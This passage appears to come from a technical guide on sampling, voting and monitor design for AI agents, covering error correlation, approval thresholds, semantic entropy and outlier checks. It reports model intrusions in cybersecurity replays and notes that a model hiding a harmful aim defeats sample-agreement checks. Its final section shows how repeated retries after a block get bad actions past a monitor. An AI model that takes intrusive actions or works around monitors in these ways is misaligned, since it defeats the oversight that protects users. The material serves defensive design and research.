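In a long task, this condition must hold at every step. If the correct answer at one step had a probability of 0.4 against a single rival, the whole run's chance of success would be at most 23%, even if every other step were perfect. Testing a random sample of steps would probably miss such a step. Meyerson and colleagues found that a few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason, and they suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one bad wording doesn't affect them all.

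The effect of voting on harmful actions depends on how often the agent proposes them. If an agent proposes a harmful action 1% of the time and the same safe action otherwise, sampling until one action leads by three votes reduces the chance of harm to about one in 970,000. If it proposes the harmful action 60% of the time, the same rule raises the chance of harm to 77%. These figures assume that the votes are independent, but votes from the same model often share errors.

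### Voting on actions before they run

An agent's actions have effects, so the program must hold the vote before it carries out any of them. If five copies of a refund agent each carried out their own decision, the customer might receive five refunds. The program should instead collect five proposals, count the votes for each action and carry out only the winning action.

Voting over complete runs is harder to use. Each run needs its own copy of the environment, and a developer can't easily get several copies of a user's computer, as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. Voting also happens too late to change decisions within each run. In the question-answering experiment in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, voting on final answers improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action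 often led several runs to the same wrong answer.

The program must also recognise when differently worded proposals mean the same thing. Suppose an agent samples ten proposals for freeing up disk space. Six are differently worded questions to the user about which files to delete, and four contain the same command to delete a folder. If the program counts only exact matches, the deletion wins with four votes because each of the six questions gets only one.

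*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to group equivalent actions before counting votes. The model might merge "N/A" with "Not found", but was told to keep actions separate when in doubt. On the GoBrowse benchmark of web tasks, voting without this grouping lowered the success rate from 83.3% with one proposal per step to 80.1% with 32. With grouping, the success rate was 84.5% with eight proposals but only 82.1% with 16.

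Grouping actions too freely is also dangerous. If the program treated moving a file to the recycle bin and deleting it permanently as the same action, votes for moving the file could lead the program to delete it permanently.

Finally, each proposal must be small enough to compare. Two clicks on the same button match easily, but two long emails or chains of commands almost never do. A developer can split a long action into parts, for instance by taking a vote on whether to refund a customer and how much, then generating the email once.

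### Cost and accuracy on less tidy tasks

Web tasks lack the neat structure of the Towers of Hanoi, and voting on each action has given mixed results there. Lee and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with the open model gpt-oss-120b:

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
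| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, most of the gain came from the first five proposals. On Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites, success fell as the number of votes rose. Lee and colleagues think that similar actions probably still split the vote. The action the model proposed most often may also have been wrong more often on these harder tasks, in which case adding votes would have made the wrong action more likely to win. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the decline.

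With five proposals, success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 20.2% to 27.4% when another call to the same model picked one of them, instead of a vote count. But the extra call sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened and 46.9% of the rest, though harder tasks may have led to more overruling.

Lee and colleagues therefore designed a method called CATTS, which follows the vote when the proposals mostly agree and makes the extra call only when they are divided. Its best settings achieved 47.9% on WebArena-Lite with 405,000 tokens per task, and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web with 922,000. The researchers chose these settings using the test tasks, which tends to inflate the results. The average over all the settings they tried on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, compared with 42.4% for plain voting.

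Developers could instead use the extra tokens for reasoning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a Gemma 3 model the same number of tokens per turn for either several short answers and a vote, or one answer with written reasoning. On long tasks, voting helped only slightly and reasoning helped much more.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes much stronger claims for business use. It describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits work into small actions and takes votes across different models. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions and a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability. The improvement is the ratio of an assumed 5% error rate to 3.4 per million. The main calculation also assumes that models make errors independently. By the rule of three, a test would need about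 880,000 consecutive actions without an error to support a rate that low.

Bhandari and colleagues tested step-by-step selection on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a stronger model instead of a vote choosing the best proposal. With four proposals per turn, the success rate of K2-Horizon-375B rose from 73.3% to 77.9%, but eight proposals gave only 76.7%. Qwen3.6-35B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, but the models together generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. Kimi-K3, one of the selecting models, solves about 88% of these tasks alone in public tests with different agent software, so a developer might do better to give it the whole task.

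This experiment also provides a little evidence about risky behaviour. An automatic judge reviewed runs on 36 of the harder tasks and flagged risky actions in 10% of Qwen's ordinary runs and 3% of its runs with selection. For K2-Horizon, the share rose from 3% to 4% with selection. Neither change was statistically significant. The selecting model's instructions were to choose the action most likely to make progress, and they did not mention safety.

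## Shared errors in samples and ensembles

A majority vote corrects an error only when most of the voters get that case right. Suppose three reviewers, each wrong 10% of the time, vote on whether to allow an agent's proposed action. The majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10% if all three are wrong on the same cases, which is no better than using one reviewer. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on its error correlation, the degree to which its members fail on the same cases.

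### The effective number of votes

Count each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A vote that is wrong with probability $e$ has a variance of $e(1-e)$. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $r$, the average of $N$ votes has a variance of

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)r\bigr]$$

When the votes are independent, $r$ is zero and the variance falls in proportion to $N$. When $r$ is positive, the term in brackets grows with $N$ and cancels much of the benefit. Dividing $N$ by that term gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary equally:

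$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated this number, called the effective number of votes, for nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine models provided $9/(1+8\times0.391)\approx2.18$ effective votes. The first five models provided 1.96. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so an unlimited number of models with this correlation would provide about 2.6.

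A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that provided about 2.6 effective votes and was still more accurate than any single judge in it. The formula describes how much an average varies, but a majority vote can be right or wrong for reasons that the average correlation doesn't capture.

### How 28 models voted

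Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Twenty were open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The other eight, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each came from a different provider's online service. Every model approved or rejected items in four tasks:

- Fact checking: 400 claims, each with evidence that supports or refutes it.
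- Mathematics: 400 worked solutions, half with a planted arithmetic error.
- Code review: 357 short programs, 157 of them with a change that makes them fail a test.
- Truthfulness: 400 answers, each either true or a common misconception.

Each model voted on each item once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7, replying with a single word.

Li and Hai measured the correlation between agents' hidden scores rather than their votes. They assume that each agent gives a case a normally distributed score and errs if the score passes a cut-off. The correlation between two agents' scores, called the latent error correlation, is usually larger than the correlation between their votes. The formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$ uses the vote correlation, which is about 0.37 for two agents that are each right 80% of the time and have a latent correlation of 0.6. When one of these agents is wrong, the other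 is wrong about half the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent.

Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote over three samples therefore reduced the loss, which combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, by an average of only 0.001. Open models from different families had average correlations of 0.58 on items they should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected.

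Larger committees of different models helped on three of the four tasks. Going from three models to 25 reduced the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 in fact checking, with similar reductions in code review and truthfulness. In mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

The one-word format probably made repeated samples more alike. When five of the models reasoned before voting on 200 of the fact-checking items, the correlation between samples from the same model fell from 1.00 to about 0.80. With so few items, the true figure could be between 0.60 and 0.98. The estimates also leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything in a task, because it is hard to estimate the correlation from votes that are nearly all the same.

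### The error floor for an unlimited majority

If every agent has the same accuracy and every pair has the same latent correlation, the scores have a simple form. Agent $i$'s score is

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_i$$

where $\rho$ is the latent correlation, $W$ is a component that all the agents share on a given case, and $U_i$ is agent $i$'s own component. These components are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The agent errs if $Z_i$ is above a cut-off $c$. For an agent with accuracy $p$, $c=\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

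In an unlimited committee, half of the agents' own components are above zero and half are below. More than half of the agents therefore err exactly when the shared part, $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$, is above $c$. The probability of this is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For agents that are 80% accurate, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.842. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.775$ gives 1.087, and a standard normal variable falls below −1.087 about 13.9% of the time. One agent errs in 20% of cases, so adding an unlimited number of others removes less than a third of the errors. The floor is much lower for more accurate agents:

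| Latent correlation | 80% accurate agents | 95% accurate agents | 99% accurate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% | 1.7% | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, showed that even the best possible way of combining the votes can't get below the same floor when true and false statements are equally common.

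The exact figures depend on the normal distribution, which implies that some cases will mislead most of the agents. Agents in real committees differ in their accuracies and correlations, so Li and Hai also fitted a more detailed version of the model to half of their items and used it to predict losses on the other half. It explained 96.7% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84.0% for a version that assumed independent errors.

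### Errors that vary between draws

These results seem to conflict with the success of MAKER, which used votes from a single small model to complete more than a million steps without a mistake, but the kind of error is different. A new sample will probably correct an occasional slip on a question the model usually answers correctly, but most new samples will repeat the mistake if the model has misjudged the question itself.

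Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express this difference mathematically. For any one question, samples from a model are independent draws. Their errors are correlated across a set of questions only because some questions are harder than others. If the model answers question $k$ correctly with probability $p_k$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these probabilities, the correlation between votes is

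$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

The following three models each have an accuracy of 80%, and every question has two possible answers:

| How often the model errs | Vote correlation | Accuracy of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time on half the questions, never on the rest | 0.25 | 100% |
| 80% of the time on a fifth of the questions, 5% on the rest | 0.56 | 80% |
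| Always on a fifth of the questions, never on the rest | 1 | 80% |

In the first row, the right answer is the more likely one on every question, so voting eventually removes every error even though the votes are correlated. In the second row, voting doesn't reduce the overall error rate, because its gains on the easier questions cancel its losses on the harder ones.

MAKER's steps resembled the first row, because the right move was almost always the most likely answer. Li and Hai's models had to judge whether a whole program or solution was correct, and on many items their most likely verdict was wrong. Dividing a task into small steps helps voting only if it turns misjudgements into slips. If an agent has misunderstood which files a user wants to delete, it can carry out each small step of the deletion correctly and still delete the wrong files.

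Fortuna and Bertalanič tested up to 30 copies of each of 13 open models on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of their combined vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the set. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The two that reasoned first gained more, 7.2 and 2.8 points, between one copy and 30. Different lines of reasoning probably give a model more chances to avoid the same mistake.

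Raising the temperature did not give the same benefit as reasoning. At higher temperatures, samples from Qwen2.5-7B were less correlated and more likely to include a right answer, but voting was no more accurate because the added variety was mostly different wrong answers. Low correlation alone therefore does not show that voting will help. Developers also need to check, on cases with known answers, how often the model's most common answer is wrong.

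### Different models with the same errors

Using several models instead of several samples helps only if the models misjudge different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

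After adjusting for accuracy and other known features, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. Accuracy made a larger difference in the first set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Choosing the most accurate models for an ensemble can therefore mean choosing models whose errors are more alike.

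Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the majority often chose a different answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

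The vote lost to the best model partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave weak models equal weight. The weakest of the 15 models scored only 57.7%, but its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and the vote did much better than that. If their errors had been independent, however, the vote should have been right at least 98% of the time. To choose the best model instead of voting, a developer first has to test the candidates on questions with known answers.

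Unanimous votes can be misleading too. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because people disagree on many of the items, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes.

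### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

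Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

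The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then gave wrong results in borderline cases. More than one programmer also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The students had not copied from each other, and shared faults occurred across the two universities, so some parts of the problem were apparently easy to get wrong.

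Majority voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that an average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. In a randomly chosen group of three, two or more programs would have failed together in about 37 cases, so a majority vote would have failed roughly one-nineteenth as often as a single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed in only about one case. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might work but be less reliable than the theory predicted, and warned that their result came from a single application.

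Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent when a developer needs extremely low failure rates. Joint failures would be too rare to measure.

### Using models from different developers

A second model usually helps more than a second sample from the same model, but choosing one from a different developer is only a weak guide to whether its errors will differ. After adjusting for accuracy and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference in error correlation between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. *A Jury, Not an Electorate*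 (2026) reports that pairs of models with a shared training lineage agreed on errors 42.0% of the time, and other pairs 43.9%. *SynthAVE* is an exception, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but its panel also varied the prompts, so some pairs within a family may have been very similar configurations.

Weaker members can also reduce the accuracy of a mixed ensemble. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the best team of five different models scored 83.2% in a vote, 22 points above the average of its members but below the 86.8% of its strongest member. Combining models worked better when the task was to estimate a quantity. The combined estimates of five small models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of them alone. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, whereas a vote only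 selects one of the answers.

Developers can better choose which models to combine by measuring their errors on labelled cases. Turkmen and colleagues built an ensemble by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provided the most new information about the correct label. On three datasets, this worked better than choosing the same number of models by accuracy alone. The method requires enough labelled cases to show which errors the models share, and developers may have very few for rare harmful actions.

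### Different information and outside checks

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they have the same false information. If a customer sends a forged receipt, five different models that all read it may approve the same refund. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine voters. If each voter errs independently 20% of the time, the majority errs in 1.96% of cases. If misleading evidence raises each voter's error rate to 80% in one case in ten, the majority errs in 11.57% of all cases.

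Giving reviewers different sources can keep them from making the same errors. For example, one reviewer could read the customer's message while another sees only the payment records. Each might be less accurate with less information, so a developer would need to test whether the combination is better. Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated how much shared evidence can matter, but they did not test this with real agents.

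An outside check is useful for the same reason. A conventional program can look up whether a payment exists, enforce a refund limit or run a set of software tests, and a persuasive but false message won't change its result. But it checks only the conditions that somebody thought to include. People can also write the same mistake into separate programs, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

The check must stay accurate when the voters are wrong. In the nine-voter example, a verifier that decides every case and errs 2% of the time, whether or not the evidence is misleading, reduces the overall error rate from 11.57% to 2%. If the verifier always errs on misleading evidence and 2% of the time otherwise, the overall rate is 11.8%, slightly worse than with no verifier. A second language model that reads the same forged receipt could fail this way.

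Comparing the voters' reasoning can help when at least one of them is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model examine the points where the voters' reasoning diverged and choose the better-supported branch. This was about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If every voter makes the same mistake, the method has no diverging reasoning to compare.

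### Approval thresholds set by cost

A committee of $n$ voters doesn't have to follow the majority. It can approve an action only if at least $k$ members approve it. Raising $k$ lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more safe ones, so the best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai write the expected loss as

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\text{good}) + \kappa\,P(\text{approve}\mid\text{bad}), \qquad \kappa=\frac{\pi_B\,c_B}{\pi_G\,c_G}$$

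where $\pi_B$ and $\pi_G$ are the shares of bad and good cases, $c_B$ is the cost of approving a bad case, and $c_G$ is the cost of rejecting a good one.

Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful, and approving a harmful action costs 1,000 times as much as blocking a safe one. Then $\kappa$ is $0.01\times1{,}000/0.99\approx10.1$. Each of five reviewers approves 90% of safe actions, independently of the others, and 20% of harmful ones. The last two columns compare independent errors on harmful actions with a situation where 10% of harmful actions fool every reviewer and the rest fool each reviewer independently 11% of the time:

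| Approvals required | Safe actions blocked | Harmful actions approved, independent errors | Harmful actions approved, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 41.0% | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If the reviewers' errors are independent, requiring four approvals gives the lowest loss, about 0.15, compared with 0.59 for a simple majority and 0.41 for unanimity. If they share errors, four approvals is still the best of the three thresholds, but the loss rises to about 1.10, because a stricter threshold can't stop an action that fools every reviewer. Blocking every action would have a loss of 1, so doing that would be better than using the committee.

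Li and Hai tested thresholds on real votes, with values of $\kappa$ from 0.25 to 4. They chose each threshold using half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. The chosen thresholds reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four fifths of that reduction came from taking costs into account while assuming independent errors, and the rest from including the measured correlations. For committees of samples from a single model, the reduction was only 2.0%, because samples that nearly always agree give almost the same result at any threshold.

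If reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, eight approvals out of nine can be better evidence that an action is safe than nine. A few independent doubts are normal for a good case, while complete agreement may mean that something has misled every reviewer. A committee can also abstain when its members disagree, as in consensus sampling, but this does not catch an error that they all share.

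Shared errors affect which decisions a developer should send for an outside check. In the example from Krishnamaneni and Kurni, checking close votes works better than checking cases at random when each voter errs 80% of the time on cases with misleading evidence. If voters err 90% of the time on those cases, nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong. If each method then checks about 24% of all cases, checking close votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, and random checks leave 9.41%. Ranking cases by how much a check is expected to reduce the error puts unanimous votes first and leaves an error rate of 6.73%.

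## Fresh samples as a check on a proposed action

A program can sample several proposals to choose an action by vote, or to check an action that an agent has already proposed. To check an action before it runs, the program draws a few fresh proposals from the same context and groups them by meaning. If none of them matches the proposed action, that action may be a rare accident of sampling. The program can then pause, run one of the other proposals instead, or ask a person.

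### How often a rare action stands out

Suppose that actions equivalent to the proposed one have probability $r$ in the current context. The chance that none of $m$ fresh draws matches it is

$$(1-r)^m$$

If a model proposes an action once in 1,000 times, five fresh samples will all differ from it 99.5% of the time, because $0.999^5 \approx 0.995$. If the model proposes the action 90% of the time, all five will differ only once in 100,000 times. The check can therefore catch a harmful action that the model rarely proposes, but not one that it usually proposes, so agreement among samples is weak evidence that an action is safe if the model may be hiding a harmful aim.

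Anthropic's replays of its cybersecurity incidents allow a rough estimate of how the check would have performed. If each fresh draw had a 69% chance of proposing an intrusion, the rate in Claude Opus 4.7's replays, there would be only a 0.3% chance that none of five draws proposed one, so the check would almost never have raised an alarm. But it would have had about a 75% chance of flagging the internal research model's decision to stop, because that model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

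Harmless variety causes false alarms. If an agent has 20 good ways to continue, all equally likely, each has a probability of 5%, and none of five fresh samples will match the proposed action 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). If the program treats all 20 as equivalent, every sample matches and there is no alarm.

Grouping can't remove every false alarm, because some alternatives really are different. In the refund example at a temperature of 1, the agent denies the request with probability 0.019 and otherwise chooses one of three other actions. If only the denial is harmful, the check performs as follows:

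| Fresh draws | Denials flagged | Other actions flagged | Share of alarms that are denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 14% | 11% |
| 10 | 83% | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 68% | 0.9% | 59% |
| 50 | 38% | 0.007% | 99% |

Drawing more samples makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes a second denial more likely to appear, so that the first looks normal. With $m$ samples, the check in effect tests whether an action's probability is above or below about $1/m$. A developer who draws more samples could therefore raise the alarm when few samples match, instead of only when none do.

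The program can save money by stopping at the first match. If the action has probability $r$ and the limit is $m$ draws, the average number of draws is $(1-(1-r)^m)/r$. With a limit of five, that is about 1.1 draws for an action with a probability of 90% and almost five for a one-in-a-thousand action. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) describes a similar saving for agents that sample several proposals at every step, where sampling can stop once the first few proposals agree.

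### Semantic entropy

The idea of measuring disagreement by meaning comes from research on made-up answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a measure called semantic entropy to predict when a model was likely to invent an answer. The method samples several answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group. *CoE* (2026) gives the formula as

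$$SE = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the total probability of group $j$. Suppose a program draws ten samples and uses each group's share of them as its probability. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. It is 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, the method distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 79% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Researchers develop method to better detect LLM bullshit*.

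Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is in a situation, whereas the outlier check tests one particular action. If an agent proposes a deletion that appears in only one in a thousand samples, five fresh samples will probably all contain the same other action. Their entropy is then zero, which suggests confidence, but the outlier check flags the deletion because it matches none of them. Entropy is more useful when a model's samples are split among several actions, any of which could be wrong.

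Neither measure can detect a mistake that every sample shares, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out for entropy.

### Disagreement over tool calls

An agent usually acts through a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments, such as a customer number and an amount. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested whether disagreement among samples predicts wrong calls. They drew ten samples per request from eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong call as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

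Semantic entropy scored 0.72 on the four main task types combined when the program grouped only identical text. It scored 0.74 when the program compared the structure of the calls, so that argument order didn't matter. The original method's language test, which checks whether one answer implies the other, worked worse than matching identical text.

A method that uses less compute did slightly better. It adds up the model's uncertainty about each token in a single greedy call, and it scored 0.76, or 0.78 when it counted only tokens that affect the call's meaning. The models gave tokens in a call an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for answers to factual questions. In one wrong call about Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*, a model added a year that the request didn't call for. The sampled calls all contained the same mistake and differed only in punctuation, but the token probabilities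 showed slight uncertainty about the extra argument.

The single-call method needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It may also be less informative for a model that reasons before acting, because the model can settle on an action in its written reasoning before the call begins. Fresh sampling can regenerate the reasoning as well as the call.

Holding back the 30% of calls with the most doubtful single-call scores raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the hardest type of task. Out of every 100 calls, this held back about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones.

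Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, trained a small classifier to detect doubtful calls from the differences between two to five samples. They scored a right call as 1, a wrong call as −1 and "I don't know" as 0. For a small Llama model, a filter that used only the text of the calls raised the score from 0.342 to 0.453 on one dataset. On simple Python calls, which the model mostly got right, it lowered the score from 0.710 to 0.685 because it rejected too many good calls. A filter that also used token probabilities and the model's internal activations raised the score on the Python calls to 0.743.

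Grouping actions requires knowing which differences matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that variation in which tools the agent used strongly predicted failure, but variation in arguments did not, since many of the differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. A developer still can't ignore arguments altogether, because refunds of $50 and $500 differ only in an argument. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) groups sampled programs by analysing what the code does, so two differently written programs can count as the same.

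### Disagreement between whole runs

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* also reports a larger experiment, in which agents built on four models answered 200 questions ten times each. The paper used disagreement between the runs to predict which majority answers were wrong. Its published rates imply these counts:

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
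|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57 | 31 | 12 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44 | 22 | 27 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 22 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 21 | 67 | 0.62 |

The alarm missed between 36% and 50% of the wrong answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about three in four alarms were false. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the paper reports the measure of disagreement that worked best for each model. The scoring also marked some correct answers as wrong because of small differences in wording, such as "and" instead of "&".

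Disagreement was still a better warning than the models' stated confidence. On 100 of the questions, disagreement had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, while stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple prediction based on how many steps the agent had taken.

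Three complete runs cost three times as much as one. The agents in this experiment could only search and read, but a program that controls more powerful tools has to compare proposed actions before carrying any of them out, as voting does. These experiments don't show how well that works against rare harm, because they all measured ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than one in 1,000.

### Replacing the action or asking a person

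When a proposal matches none of the fresh ones, the simplest response is to run the most common fresh proposal instead. Suppose a context offers one harmful action and one safe one, and the program draws five fresh proposals. If the harmful action has a probability of one in 1,000, replacement cuts the risk to about one in 200,000, because the action runs only when the agent proposes it and at least one fresh draw matches it. If the harmful action has a probability of 90%, replacement raises the risk to about 96%, because when the agent proposes the safe action, all five fresh draws are harmful 59% of the time, and the program then runs the harmful action instead.

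Asking a person avoids that problem if the person can tell which action is right. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent that has to put a bar of soap in a cabinet but selects a soap bottle. Its confidence in the action is only 10%, so it asks the user before continuing. Asking works best when the user knows something the agent doesn't.

People often approve requests without examining them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the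 product that uses this classifier. The participants were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

In the refund example with five fresh draws, 15% of proposals would go to a human reviewer, and eight or nine in ten of those would be false alarms. If the reviewer rejected only 13.6% of the flagged denials, the share of requests denied would fall from 1.9% to just under 1.7%. If the reviewer rejected 90%, the share would fall to about 0.3%. To keep reviewers attentive, a developer can run the check only before actions that could do serious damage.

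An alarm can also predict failure correctly and still not help, if the available response doesn't improve the outcome. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) makes this point after testing 14 measures of uncertainty as triggers for intervening. Developers therefore need to test the alarm and the response together, by comparing outcomes with and without the intervention.

### The arithmetic of retrying after a block

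Many systems have a separate monitor that can block an action. The program may then end the run or let the agent try again. Suppose a share $b$ of the agent's proposals are bad, and the monitor misses a share $u$ of bad actions and wrongly blocks a share $f$ of good ones. If the first block ends the run, a bad action gets through with probability $bu$. If the program keeps drawing independent proposals until the monitor approves one, that probability becomes

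$$\frac{bu}{bu+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

The following figures are for a monitor that stops 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones:

| Share of proposals that are bad | Harm if the first block ends the run | Harm with up to two retries | Harm if retries continue until approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100% | 0.102% | 0.102% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 24.6% | 65.7% |

When bad proposals are rare, the next proposal after a block is almost certainly good. Retrying then adds almost no risk and raises the chance of a good action from 98.0% to 99.9%. When 95% of proposals are bad, the monitor blocks most of them, but each retry gives it another chance to miss one. The agent gets past the monitor the way an outside attacker does, by trying repeatedly, even if it doesn't intend to.

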